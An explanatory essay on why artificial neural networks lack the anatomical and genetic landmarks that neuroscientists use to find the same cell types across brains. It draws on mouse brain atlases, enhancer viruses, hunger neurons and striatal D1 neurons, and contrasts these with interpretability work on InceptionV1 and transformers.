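# Missing anatomical and cell-type landmarks in artificial neural networks

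## What landmarks do for the study of brains and networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the parts of a trained artificial neural network to work out how they produce its behaviour. Its researchers have borrowed many questions and some methods from neuroscience, which does much the same for brains, but artificial networks lack the anatomical and genetic landmarks that neuroscientists use. Every mouse brain has the same regions in the same places, and the cells there switch on characteristic sets of genes, so two laboratories that have never been in contact can study the same kind of cell. The hidden parts of an artificial network have only a position in a list, and the order of that list is arbitrary within a layer.

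### Units, layers and transformers

The basic part of an artificial network is the artificial neuron, or *unit*. A unit takes the numbers that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

*h* = ReLU(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

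Here the *x*'s are the outputs of the previous layer, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. The result, *h*, is the unit's *activation*. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Units that receive the same inputs in parallel form a *layer*, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

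Much of the early work on individual units used InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same set of weights at every position in the picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent looking at InceptionV1's units one by one. It describes units that respond to curves at a particular angle, to dog heads in any pose, and to cars.

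Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from it in that proportion. *MLP blocks* process each token separately. A block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to get the activations of its hidden units, which often number many thousands. It then multiplies those activations by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The units of a transformer are these hidden neurons.

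Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds usually produce networks that perform about equally well but have quite different weights. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of weights, and everyone who loads it has exactly the same network.

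Single units can be hard to interpret because some are *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. InceptionV1's unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle common element behind the three. They point out that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

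*Superposition* is the hypothesis that neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has neurons, which it does by letting the features' directions overlap. A *feature* here is a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of units) taken to stand for one property of the input. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, since neurons would also look polysemantic in a network with few features if the directions of those features didn't line up with its units.

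### The three jobs of a landmark

A *landmark* is a mark, independent of the finding under study, that identifies a part of a brain or network. Researchers use landmarks to find the same part in another brain or network, to measure or intervene on that part alone, and to form some expectation of what it does before they run the experiment.

In the brain, for example, the cells that neuroscientists call hunger neurons sit in the arcuate nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus, and produce agouti-related protein (AgRP). Researchers can identify them in any mouse by combining their location with their active AgRP gene. To target only these cells, experimenters make cells with an active AgRP gene produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that causes a neuron to fire under blue light, and fix an optical fibre above the arcuate nucleus. The light then activates the AgRP cells without activating their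 neighbours. Anyone starting work on these cells also knows to expect that going without food will raise their activity, that stimulating them will make mice eat voraciously, and that inhibiting them will stop mice from eating.

That expectation turned out to be partly wrong, and the correction shows why the definition includes the word "independent". Recordings from awake mice had shown that the sight or smell of food alone quiets AgRP neurons within seconds, often before the first bite, so it was hard to see how these cells could drive eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated the cells of well-fed mice with light for an hour with no food present, and offered food only after switching the light off. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast, so the hunger these cells produce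 outlasts their firing. One minute of light raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation.

The account of what AgRP neurons do had changed, but they were still the same neurons because they are defined by a gene they express and their location in the brain. If "hunger neuron" had meant a cell that fires while a hungry animal eats, the new recordings would have invalidated the category.

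Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment on thirst neurons, which they located by a different gene in a different region. Stimulating these neurons with light made mice drink immediately, but an hour of stimulation before water was available had no effect on later drinking. Landmarks give researchers a prior, but a prior based on a similar cell type can be wrong.

In artificial networks, for example, unit 447 in the mixed4c layer of InceptionV1 (4c:447) detects cars, and Olah and colleagues traced how the network assembles a car from wheels and windows. Within the published checkpoint, the layer name and unit number work better than any gene for finding the unit and manipulating it alone. Anyone who loads the file can find it immediately and set it to zero with a line of code, without changing neighboring units. But the number doesn't indicate that the unit detects cars, so newcomers know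 what to expect of it only from what earlier researchers have written.

Suppose someone retrains InceptionV1 from a new seed. Reordering a layer's units, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged (a property called permutation symmetry), so nothing in training ties a car detector to slot 447. To find one, the researcher has to show the network pictures of cars and see which units respond. She is then identifying the unit by the same response she wanted to study, and the new network has no independent marker, comparable to the AgRP gene, that she could use to check the identification.

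### Why tools depend on targets

Landmarks have shaped which tools neuroscientists build. The first scientific goal of the BRAIN Initiative, a large US government programme, was to identify the brain's cell types and give researchers experimental access to them. The results include viral tools called enhancer AAVs. The Allen Institute's *Scientists create next generation of tools in battle against brain disease* describes their two components as a harmless virus that carries DNA into cells and an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that acts as a switch for the chosen type of cell.

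Scientific American's *Engineered Viruses Make Neurons Glow and Treat Brain Disease* reports that a consortium of 247 scientists found and tested more than 1,000 of these tools and made them freely available. Previously, separate laboratories had produced them slowly. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* lists more than 400 for the basal ganglia alone, a set of deep brain structures. The developers checked these against a shared catalogue of cell types. The same project ranks candidate enhancers by how likely they are to target the corresponding cells in other mammals.

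Once someone builds the tool, every laboratory that studies the cell type can use it for its own questions. Three studies of AgRP neurons, for example, asked different questions, but their results can be combined because they concern the same cells. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* used light to confirm the identity of the recorded cells. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* used light to stimulate the cells in mice that lacked one of their chemical messengers, neuropeptide Y. Feeding normally rose within 20 minutes of the light coming on, but without the messenger it did not rise in the first hour. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* studied how mice learn to associate a place with eating.

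This kind of access is less specific than the AgRP case suggests. Shima, Sugino and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Mammalian enhancer trap resource for discovering and manipulating neuronal cell types* that a gene that marks one cell type is often active in several others, which is why many mouse lines built on marker genes reach more cells than their makers wanted.

With networks, a researcher usually has to decide first whether to study attention heads, single units, directions in activation space or circuits. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states plainly that the analysis will fail if this choice is wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose as a principle that researchers treat the neuron, feature or circuit they study as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from the levels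 above and below.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why the step is hard by comparing it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program without variable names. The engineer must work out how to divide the memory into variables, and then what each variable stands for. A researcher studying a neural network must do the same with its activations. Activation functions help somewhat, because they often encourage features to line up with individual units, but polysemantic neurons show that the alignment is far from complete.

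Neuroscience's success with tools may therefore transfer only in part. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of methods that have crossed over. Researchers developed representational similarity analysis for measurements of human brain activity, and the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, is essentially the multi-voxel pattern analysis used in brain imaging. Both methods work on patterns across many cells or units, and neither requires knowing the cell types. Tools designed for a specific cell type or anatomical structure are harder to carry over.

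It is also unclear how successful neuroscience's methods have been, and so how much success there is to transfer to artificial networks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their standard analyses of recorded activity identify what they are looking for, and proposes testing those analyses on artificial networks. This doubt about analysing recordings does not reduce the value of targeting a chosen cell type with light or a virus.

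### What full access offers instead

There is a strong argument that networks are much easier to study than brains, although all of this can make them sound harder. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the reasons. Olah, the first author of *Zoom In* and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says he knows little neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is.

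Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, with limited choice of which ones, and for a limited number of stimuli. Researchers studying an artificial network routinely collect every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to exactly the same units the next day. They also have the strength of every connection, because the weights are stored in the network's file. Neuroscientists work for years towards a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and Olah notes that even a finished one would not give them the connection strengths. Convolutional networks also have far fewer distinct units to study, because one set of weights serves every position in the image. Olah puts the primary visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons, and the early vision layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, at about 1,000 units, which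 is few enough for a small team to look at every one.

Experiments are easier too. In feature visualization, a researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise one unit's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it raised that activation, which distinguishes a detector of dog heads from a detector of something that merely tends to accompany dogs. Interventions also take very little effort. Olah's examples include ablating units in an image generator to remove trees and windows from its pictures, and ablating features in a game-playing agent so that it no longer detects one particular enemy but keeps its other skills. In another example, researchers rewrote a large part of a network by hand and put it back in.

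The last advantage Olah lists, that researchers studying InceptionV1 all have the identical model, bears most directly on landmarks. Two neuroscientists who study the same species still study different brains, and even the discoverer of an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because probes come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 as the car detector, and he could recognise by eye which units a colleague elsewhere had used in a picture posted online. He describes thousands of such units as a shared web of "footholds" that make the rest of the network easier to explore.

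This argument seems right for a single checkpoint, where a foothold like 4c:447 serves as a landmark for everyone who works on that file. It is harder to extend to other models. Researchers can easily record from and intervene on any network whose weights they have, but the shared web of footholds belongs to InceptionV1, and they have to rebuild it for each new model. Developers replace their models often, and outsiders never get the weights for many of the strongest ones, so the community that could share the footholds is sometimes a single company.

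Quick searches partly make up for this. If finding the car detector in a new network takes an afternoon, the lack of a marker gene matters less. But a search by function finds only what someone thought to look for, and it can't independently confirm that the unit it finds is the counterpart of the one in the old network.

Olah restated the case in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, this time about language models. He argued that researchers have all the weights, can freeze and reset the model, and can run far more experiments than on any mouse. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) agrees with the technical points but considers them poorly suited to the audience, and reports that an openly hostile question drew applause. The objection was mostly that people who stayed in neuroscience tend to want to understand animals, and a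 more convenient intelligent system does not help them much with that.

### Three views of the missing landmarks

One view is that the lack of such landmarks seriously handicaps the study of artificial networks. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) give some of the best support for this view in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*. They argue that genetic cell types and pressure to keep wiring short break permutation symmetry in brains, and that such biological constraints can tie a neuron's responses so closely to an algorithm that researchers can use the responses to identify it. Dopamine neurons, for example, helped researchers recognise that the brain learns from reward by temporal difference learning. Ordinary artificial networks have neither genetic cell types nor pressure to keep wiring short. They can share two other constraints that Whittington and Dorrell stress,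 activity that cannot go below zero and a penalty on energy use, so the handicap need not be total. If this view is right, findings about parts of one network should carry over poorly to the next, and each new model should take about as much work to understand as the last.

Another possibility is that researchers can learn substitutes for landmarks. The essay *Neural networks and the human body* notes that medicine was lucky to have organs neatly separated by membranes, finds no such obvious scale in networks, and calls for a shared atlas across several models. Its entries could include matched units, recurring unit types, modules, and the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from activations. A substitute counts as a landmark only if it holds up on evidence that wasn't used to produce it. The right level for landmarks may also be higher than individual components. Hu and colleagues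 cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed.

The remaining view is that landmarks are needed only when instruments are poor, and that someone who can see every weight and try every intervention can work out what each network does without them. The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some reason for doubt. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that a map of all the worm's neurons and their connections did not by itself explain its behavior. A defender of full access can reply that the map lacked connection strengths, which are available for artificial networks. Olah's position is less simple than his 2021 list suggests. In a 2022 note he calls finding and understanding interpretable neurons arguably the central task,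 and access to the weights does not settle which neurons those are.

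## How neuroscientists find the same cells in different brains

Anatomists have sorted neurons into types for more than a century, using their shape, connections, chemistry and firing patterns. These methods broadly agree but often classify individual cells differently. Hongkui Zeng, who directs brain science at the Allen Institute, argued in a 2022 review that the lack of a reproducible label for a cell type is often a major obstacle to relating one study to another. If one laboratory describes an inhibitory neuron by its branches and another by its rapid firing, neither can tell whether they have found the same type of cell.

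Neuroscientists now base such labels on a cell's location, its development and the genes it expresses. They can also check one kind of label against another, and several of the results below depend on these checks.

### Regions, layers and coordinates

The oldest landmark neuroscientists use is location. A mouse brain has 11 major regions, including the cortex, the striatum, the hypothalamus and the cerebellum. Each contains smaller areas, down to compact groups of neurons called nuclei. AgRP neurons, for example, are found in the arcuate nucleus. The regions are arranged the same way in every normal mouse because they grow from the same parts of the embryo. Anatomists can see many of the borders in a stained slice of tissue because the size or density of the cells changes there.

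The cortex, the sheet of tissue that covers most of the brain's surface, also has six layers. Neurons in different layers tend to send their axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) to different places. For instance, many neurons in layer 6 project to the thalamus, while those that project to the spinal cord are in layer 5. Knowing that a recording came from layer 5 of the motor cortex therefore rules out many cell types.

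Brains vary a little in size and shape, and two anatomists may draw the border of the same region in different places. A common coordinate framework removes much of this problem. The standard one for mice, the Allen Institute's CCFv3, is a three-dimensional reference brain with the region borders drawn in. Registration software stretches and bends images of a new brain until they fit the reference. Every cell then has three coordinates, and researchers can compare it with cells at the same coordinates in other registered brains.

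Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, placed millions of cells in this framework and found that many of its borders coincide with changes in cell type. For example, two types of thalamic neuron each fit neatly inside one nucleus. The match at such fine borders is only partly independent evidence, because the team used some distinctive cell types to align the images. But the small adjustments made during alignment could hardly have produced the broad pattern, in which most groups of neurons occur mainly in one of the 11 regions.

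Coordinates are less useful where different cell types are mixed together. For each cell, Zhang and colleagues counted the types of neuron among its 50 nearest neighbours, and found the most in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. A neuroscientist who lowers an optical fibre into one of these regions will illuminate a mixture of types, and needs some other way to tell them apart.

### How development gives a cell its identity

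Part of a neuron's identity comes from its lineage, the series of cell divisions that produced it. Many inhibitory neurons of the cortex, for example, arise outside it, in temporary swellings of the embryonic forebrain called ganglionic eminences, and migrate in. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found that in adult mice the gene expression of these cells still divides them into groups, which probably reflect the eminence they came from. The hypothalamic cells that make the hormone GnRH start out even further away, in the embryonic tissue that lines the nose, and form a class of their own in the atlas.

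An embryonic cell also responds to its position. Signalling molecules spread from particular places in the embryo, so their concentration falls with distance. Different concentrations switch on different *transcription factors*, proteins that bind to DNA and turn other genes on or off. The Hox genes code for a family of these factors that divide the body into regions from head to tail, in the same order as the genes sit on the chromosome. Yao and colleagues found traces of that order in the adult hindbrain. *Hoxb2* and *Hoxb3* are active over a wider area than *Hoxb4* and *Hoxb5*, and *Hoxb8* is active only towards the back and side of the medulla.

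Many of these early signals fade as the embryo grows, so something else has to maintain their effects. Master transcription factors called *terminal selectors* do this by switching on the genes that give a mature neuron its character, such as those for its chemical messenger and receptors, and usually keeping them on for the rest of the cell's life. Zeng reports that researchers have identified terminal selectors for a number of neuron types in worms, flies and mice. She also cites a proposal that a new cell type can appear only when a new combination of master factors evolves. If that is right, gene expression is a good guide to cell type because the genome encodes the types.

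The same factor can do different jobs in different parts of the body. *Gata2*, *Gata3* and *Tal1* together mark inhibitory neurons in the midbrain and part of the hindbrain, but biologists know them best as master regulators of blood formation. Researchers therefore usually identify a cell type by a combination of factors and the region where the cell is found.

### How researchers build a cell atlas

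A cell atlas catalogues these marks. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different set of them. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, so the cell's RNA shows which genes it uses. Yao and colleagues built their atlas of the whole adult mouse brain from RNA data.

The team first cut mouse brains into known regions and separated the tissue into single cells. Using tiny droplets, they gave all the RNA from each cell a chemical tag specific to that cell, so they could sequence many cells at once and still sort the results by cell. This produced a table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count of RNA molecules in each entry. The team collected about 7 million rows, equal to roughly 5% of the cells in a mouse brain. They discarded about 3 million because the data were poor or came from debris or from two cells stuck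 together.

Software then grouped cells with similar rows. It split all the cells into large groups, then kept splitting each group until the remaining differences were too small to justify another split. The researchers chose that threshold, and a different one would have given more or fewer clusters. The team compared every pair of clusters and found 8,460 genes that help tell them apart.

Some clusters are more alike than others, so Yao and colleagues arranged them in a hierarchy. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two patterns of gene expression, which reaches 1 when expression of the same genes rises and falls in proportion in both clusters. Transcription factor genes separated the clusters best, so the team used them to build the hierarchy and then corrected a small share of the memberships. The finished atlas has 34 classes, which contain 338 subclasses, 1,201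 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

To test how robust the groups were, the team hid a fifth of the cells at a time and had a program assign them to groups using the rest. The program placed 98% of the cells correctly in the median subclass and 87% in the median cluster, so subclasses are more reliable landmarks than clusters.

When the team repeated the test with only the 534 transcription factors among the marker genes, accuracy for subclasses was still 94%, compared with 75% for 534 marker genes picked at random. This comparison somewhat favours transcription factors, because the team had used the same genes to group the clusters into subclasses. But transcription factors also did better than the random set at placing cells in clusters, which the team had formed before grouping them into subclasses.

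Breaking up the tissue loses each cell's exact position. To recover it, researchers use spatial methods such as MERFISH (multiplexed error-robust fluorescence in situ hybridization), which reads RNA inside thin slices of intact brain. Researchers assign each chosen gene a code of ones and zeros. A microscope photographs the slice over many rounds, and a gene's RNA glows only in the rounds where its code has a one. A spot that glows only in rounds 1, 4, 9 and 12 must be RNA from the gene with that code. The codes differ in several places, so a single misread round does not cause one gene to be mistaken for another.

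Zhang and colleagues imaged more than 1,100 genes in 245 slices from four mice and got 9.3 million usable cells. They gave each cell the type of the sequenced cells it most resembled. The slices contained 5,275 of the 5,322 clusters, the finest level of the catalogue. Each match had a confidence score, and 83% of the cells passed the threshold for a subclass, but only 74% passed the lower threshold for a cluster.

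The clustering had used only RNA, so the cells' positions were a fairly independent check on the results. Yao and colleagues could predict a neuron's subclass from its coordinates and its location from its gene expression, and most errors were between closely related subclasses or neighbouring areas. Gene expression and location matched less closely for inhibitory neurons, many of which are spread across several areas of the cortex.

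Most neuronal subclasses have names that combine a region, one or more marker genes and a chemical messenger. For instance, "AV Col27a1 Glut" refers to neurons in the anteroventral nucleus of the thalamus that express the gene *Col27a1* and release glutamate. Another laboratory can get most of the information it needs to find the cells from the name.

Few genes identify a cell type on their own. *Agrp*, the marker of the hunger neurons, is one of a small group of genes that are highly active in only one or a few clusters. By contrast, 1,340 clusters express *Foxp2*, so it can't identify a type by itself.

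The number of types also depends on the data and the method. The Broad Institute, working separately from the Allen Institute, sequenced 4.4 million nuclei from mouse brains and found 16 classes and 5,030 clusters. The Allen Institute's *New Consensus Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy Available for Download and Programmatic Access* merges the two datasets into 43 classes, 414 subclasses, 1,386 supertypes and 6,721 clusters. Anyone who cites a cluster therefore has to say which version of the catalogue it comes from.

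For the human brain, the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, based on more than 3 million nuclei. The human atlas covers a far smaller fraction of the brain than the mouse atlas does, so its smaller numbers do not mean that humans have fewer types of brain cell. Scientific American reports that the tissue came from only three dead men, apart from one sample of motor cortex from a woman.

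The successor project, the BRAIN Initiative's cell atlas network (BICAN), is sampling much more widely. Its November 2026 data release covers 1,018 human and animal donors, up from 457 in May (BICAN, 2026).

Atlases of the developing brain followed those of the adult brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a package of 12 studies by an international consortium. One used more than 1.2 million mouse cells to build a family tree of inhibitory forebrain neurons, some of which cross entire brain regions to reach their final place. Another used more than 770,000 cells to trace the development of the mouse visual cortex into young adulthood, and found that new cell types still form well after birth, especially around the time the eyes open. Researchers comparing the same cell type in two young animals therefore also have to match the animals' ages.

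A third study in the package found that each area of the cortex has a characteristic mix of neuron types, and that sensory experience such as vision affects how the areas become specialised. An animal's experience can therefore change some of the features researchers use to recognise an area.

*Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* applied MERFISH to more than 18 million cells from the human fetal cortex. The six layers could be identified by their excitatory neuron types three months before they were visible in the shape and arrangement of the cells. Most areas shaded gradually into each other, but the border between the primary and secondary visual cortex was already sharp at 20 weeks of gestation. Only some of the borders on anatomical maps therefore mark an abrupt change in the tissue, while others divide a gradient.

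### From catalogue to experiment

An atlas shows researchers which genes distinguish a cell type. To experiment on living cells of that type, they also need a way to make only those cells produce a chosen protein.

The older method is to breed a transgenic mouse. Researchers put the gene for the enzyme Cre under the control of a marker gene's regulatory DNA, so that only cells in which the marker gene is active make Cre. They cross this "driver line" with mice that carry another gene behind a stop signal, which Cre cuts out. The offspring make the second gene's protein only in cells that have made Cre. This can be a fluorescent protein that labels the cells, a protein that reveals their activity by glowing when calcium enters them, or channelrhodopsin, which lets the experimenter control them with light.

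Zeng says the vast majority of what researchers know about cell types and their functions comes from genetic tools, including transgenic lines and viruses. But breeding transgenic lines takes time and is impractical in most species. Partly for this reason, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access* funds viral tools, which also work in animals such as monkeys.

These tools rely on enhancers because a virus has room for only a short piece of DNA. Researchers look for candidate enhancers with ATAC-seq, which finds the stretches of DNA that are open, meaning unpacked and accessible, in a cell. If a stretch near a marker gene is open in one cell type and closed in others, it may be an enhancer that works only in that type. For example, *A Toolkit for Targeted Neuromodulation of Striatal Direct Pathway Neurons* starts from *RGS9*, a marker gene of the striatum in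 both humans and mice, and identifies four stretches of DNA within the gene's region that are open specifically in the human striatum. The researchers put each one in a virus in front of a gene for a fluorescent protein and tested which cells lit up.

The Allen Institute has done this on a much larger scale. *A suite of enhancer AAVs and transgenic mouse lines for genetic access (2025)* reports enhancer viruses for most subclasses of cortical cells, along with fifteen new driver lines. *An enhancer-AAV toolbox to target and manipulate distinct interneuron subtypes (2025)* adds viruses for several kinds of interneurons, which are inhibitory cells that mostly connect to nearby cells. Subclasses are much coarser than the atlas's clusters. In 2022 Zeng wrote that most available tools reached broad classes, subclasses or mixtures of types, so researchers cannot yet target many of the clusters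 individually.

In *Enhancer AAV toolbox for accessing and perturbing striatal cell types and circuits*, Hunker, Wirthlin and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately such viruses hit their targets in the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that helps control movement and habits. They tested 48 viruses for *specificity*, the share of labelled cells that belong to the intended type. Specificity averaged 88%, and at least one virus reached 90% for each of the five subclasses they targeted. A piece of human DNA that earlier researchers had used to target one of these types, the cholinergic interneurons, reached at most 62% in the same tests.

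The team measured specificity in three ways, and the results mostly agreed. The exception was an interneuron type named after the genes *Pvalb* and *Pthlh*. When the researchers stained tissue for the Pvalb protein, on average only 66% of the labelled cells seemed to be the correct type. When they sequenced the cells' RNA and matched it to the mouse atlas, the figure was 92%. Many cells of this type make Pvalb, but some don't, so the researchers counted some correctly labelled cells as errors when they relied on the stain alone. A full expression profile identifies these cells more reliably, but it takes more work to obtain.

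How the virus enters the brain matters even more. The specificity of five interneuron viruses ranged from 80% to 98% when the team injected them into the bloodstream, and from 26% to 88% when injected directly into the striatum. One virus for cholinergic interneurons dropped from 94% to 26%. Direct injection puts many more virus particles into each cell, so the dose may have been too high. Combining viruses can also make them less specific. When the team injected three at once, the one for cholinergic cells also switched on in a different type of neuron in the cortex, which it had not done when injected alone. Replacing one of the other two viruses solved the problem.

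Even a perfectly specific virus can miss many of its target cells. In The Transmitter's *Expanding set of viral tools targets almost any brain cell type*, the computational biologist Andreas Pfenning points out that cells take up varying amounts of virus, and some take up none. Transgenic mice still have an advantage here. If silencing a cell type with a virus halves some behaviour, the remaining half may depend on other circuits, or on cells of the same type that the virus never reached.

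### Switching on D1 neurons in the striatum

About 95% of the neurons in the mouse striatum are medium spiny neurons. Roughly half of them carry the D1 receptor for dopamine and form the direct pathway, sending their axons mainly to the output structures of the basal ganglia. The others carry the D2 receptor and form the indirect pathway, which reaches those structures through a relay, the external globus pallidus. In the classical model, the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. D1 and D2 neurons look much alike and lie mixed together, so researchers can't reliably tell them apart by shape or location.

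Widely used driver lines for these cells also mark other cell types, a problem that Shima and colleagues described in many mouse lines. The D1 line marks some cells in layer 6 of the cortex. The D2 line marks the midbrain's dopamine neurons, which also have D2 receptors and send dense axons into the striatum. If a mouse made channelrhodopsin wherever this line makes Cre, light in the striatum would excite the dopamine neurons' axons as well as the D2 neurons. In Hunker and colleagues' comparison, an enhancer virus for D2 neurons did not mark the dopamine neurons.

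Their best D1 virus had a specificity of 99% in mice whose D1 neurons already glowed in another colour, 100% by RNA sequencing and 88% by staining RNA in the tissue. The best D2 virus scored 96%, 97% and 83% on the same tests. The axons provided an anatomical check that did not rely on genes. When the team directly injected a virus with the same D1 enhancer, they saw dense labelling in the external globus pallidus, the main target of D2 neurons, and concluded that the virus had lost its specificity.

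For the behavioural test, the researchers avoided that route. They injected a virus carrying the D1 enhancer and the channelrhodopsin gene into the fluid-filled ventricles of two-day-old mice. When the mice were three to six months old, the researchers shone blue light into the dorsal striatum through implanted fibres. In trial after trial, all eight mice began to move about and turn away from the stimulated side. The light had no effect on nine other mice that had received the same enhancer with only a fluorescent protein, so neither the light nor the virus alone can explain the movement. In earlier experiments with transgenic mice, exciting D2 neurons instead made the animals freeze and move less.

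The same mark works in other species. Hunker and colleagues injected another of their D1 viruses into the striatum of a macaque, and 95% to 97% of the labelled cells were D1 neurons. *A Toolkit for Targeted Neuromodulation of Striatal Direct Pathway Neurons* reports that acting on these neurons relieved movement problems in mice with a form of parkinsonism.

But the receptor alone does not always predict the effect. In striosomes, small patches scattered through the striatum, stimulating D1 neurons reduces movement and stimulating D2 neurons increases it. Researchers therefore need to know whether a neuron is in a striosome as well as which receptor it carries.

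### Animals whose neurons have names

Neuroscientists cannot match a particular D1 neuron in one mouse to the same neuron in another, because it has no individual counterpart there. The cell type recurs across mice, but its members are interchangeable as far as anyone can tell, and their number varies a little between animals.

Embryos of the roundworm *C. elegans* go through almost exactly the same cell divisions every time, so the same neurons appear in the same places in each worm, and every neuron has a name. AVAL, for example, is a single cell on the left side of the head that different laboratories can find in their own worms. Zeng lists the worm among the few animals with both a wiring diagram and an atlas of gene expression, so researchers can look up a given neuron's lineage, position, active genes and connections together.

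The fruit fly lies in between. Many of its neurons occur once on each side of the brain, and researchers can find the same pair in another fly. Others belong to types with many near-identical members, as in the visual system, where the same small circuit repeats across the field of view. According to Zeng, researchers have refined the classification of fly brain neurons mainly by shape and connections, because they had whole-brain images detailed enough to show both. The FlyWire project, which published the connectome of an entire adult fly brain in 2024, sorted the neurons into types this way. Its researchers tested many of the types by looking for the same neurons in an earlier, partial connectome from another fly.

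Whole-brain connectomes were not yet feasible for mammals when Zeng wrote, so atlases of mammalian brains rely mainly on gene expression. The fly is a closer comparison for artificial networks, which have no genes but whose connections researchers know completely. But researchers can use wiring to find the same neuron in a second fly only because both brains grew under much the same genetic instructions, which gave corresponding neurons similar connections.

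## How much cell types and regions reveal about function

A neuroscientist who can find the same type of cell in every mouse still has to work out what it does. Some types have one specific function, as the hunger neurons do. In other parts of the brain, especially the cortex, two cells of the same type may respond to completely different things because they receive different inputs and have changed with learning. How much the lack of cell types hinders the study of artificial networks therefore depends on which parts of the brain those networks resemble most.

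### The retina

The best evidence that cell types reveal function comes from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain, come in many types. Each type responds to something different in the image, such as a sudden dimming or movement in one direction, and occurs all across the retina. A researcher who knows a ganglion cell's type and position can therefore tell what it responds to and in which part of the scene.

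Krieger, Qiao and colleagues (2017), in *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina*, put the number of retinal ganglion cell types at 30 or more. They studied the alpha cells, which have large bodies and thick axons and occur in every mammal. "On" cells fire when the light gets brighter and "Off" cells when it gets dimmer. Sustained cells keep firing afterwards, while transient cells soon stop. Earlier researchers had described three of the four combinations in mouse alpha cells, but not On-transient. Krieger and colleagues found this missing type by using mice whose alpha cells carried a genetic label, which let them target these cells instead of coming across them by chance.

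Gene expression distinguishes even retinal ganglion cells that differ only in the direction of motion they prefer. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* pools RNA data from 77,900 ganglion cells and recovers all 45 types identified in earlier studies. One type included two groups of cells, labelled dorsal and ventral, that prefer opposite directions of motion. The new analysis split them into two clusters, with *Calb1* active in the dorsal cells and *Calb2* highly active in the ventral cells.

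*Molecular signatures of retinal ganglion cells revealed through single cell profiling* reports that researchers find more than 40 types of retinal ganglion cell whether they sort by function or by gene expression. The similar totals don't prove that the types correspond one to one, but the two classifications match closely for direction-selective cells.

This success raised expectations for the cortex. The retina specialist Richard Masland thought it might contain as many as 1,000 cell types (Chen and Macosko, 2026, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*). In 2018, Allen Institute researchers sequenced about 25,000 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex and found 133 types (Simons Foundation, *Crossing the Divide*).

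### Few types in the cortex, many in the brainstem

Atlases of the whole mouse brain showed that most types of neuron are in deeper, older-looking regions. Of the 5,322 clusters Yao and colleagues found, only 517 cover the excitatory neurons of the cortex, even including the hippocampus and olfactory areas. The hypothalamus and neighbouring extended amygdala have 1,404, and another 1,431 cover the midbrain and hindbrain neurons that release glutamate, serotonin or dopamine. The hypothalamic figure includes inhibitory neurons and the cortical one does not, so the comparison slightly understates the diversity of the cortex, but the cortex also has far more neurons.

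The Broad Institute's separate atlas shows much the same pattern. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) counted how many cell types were needed to cover 95% of the places in each structure where they could identify a neuron. The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the hindbrain.

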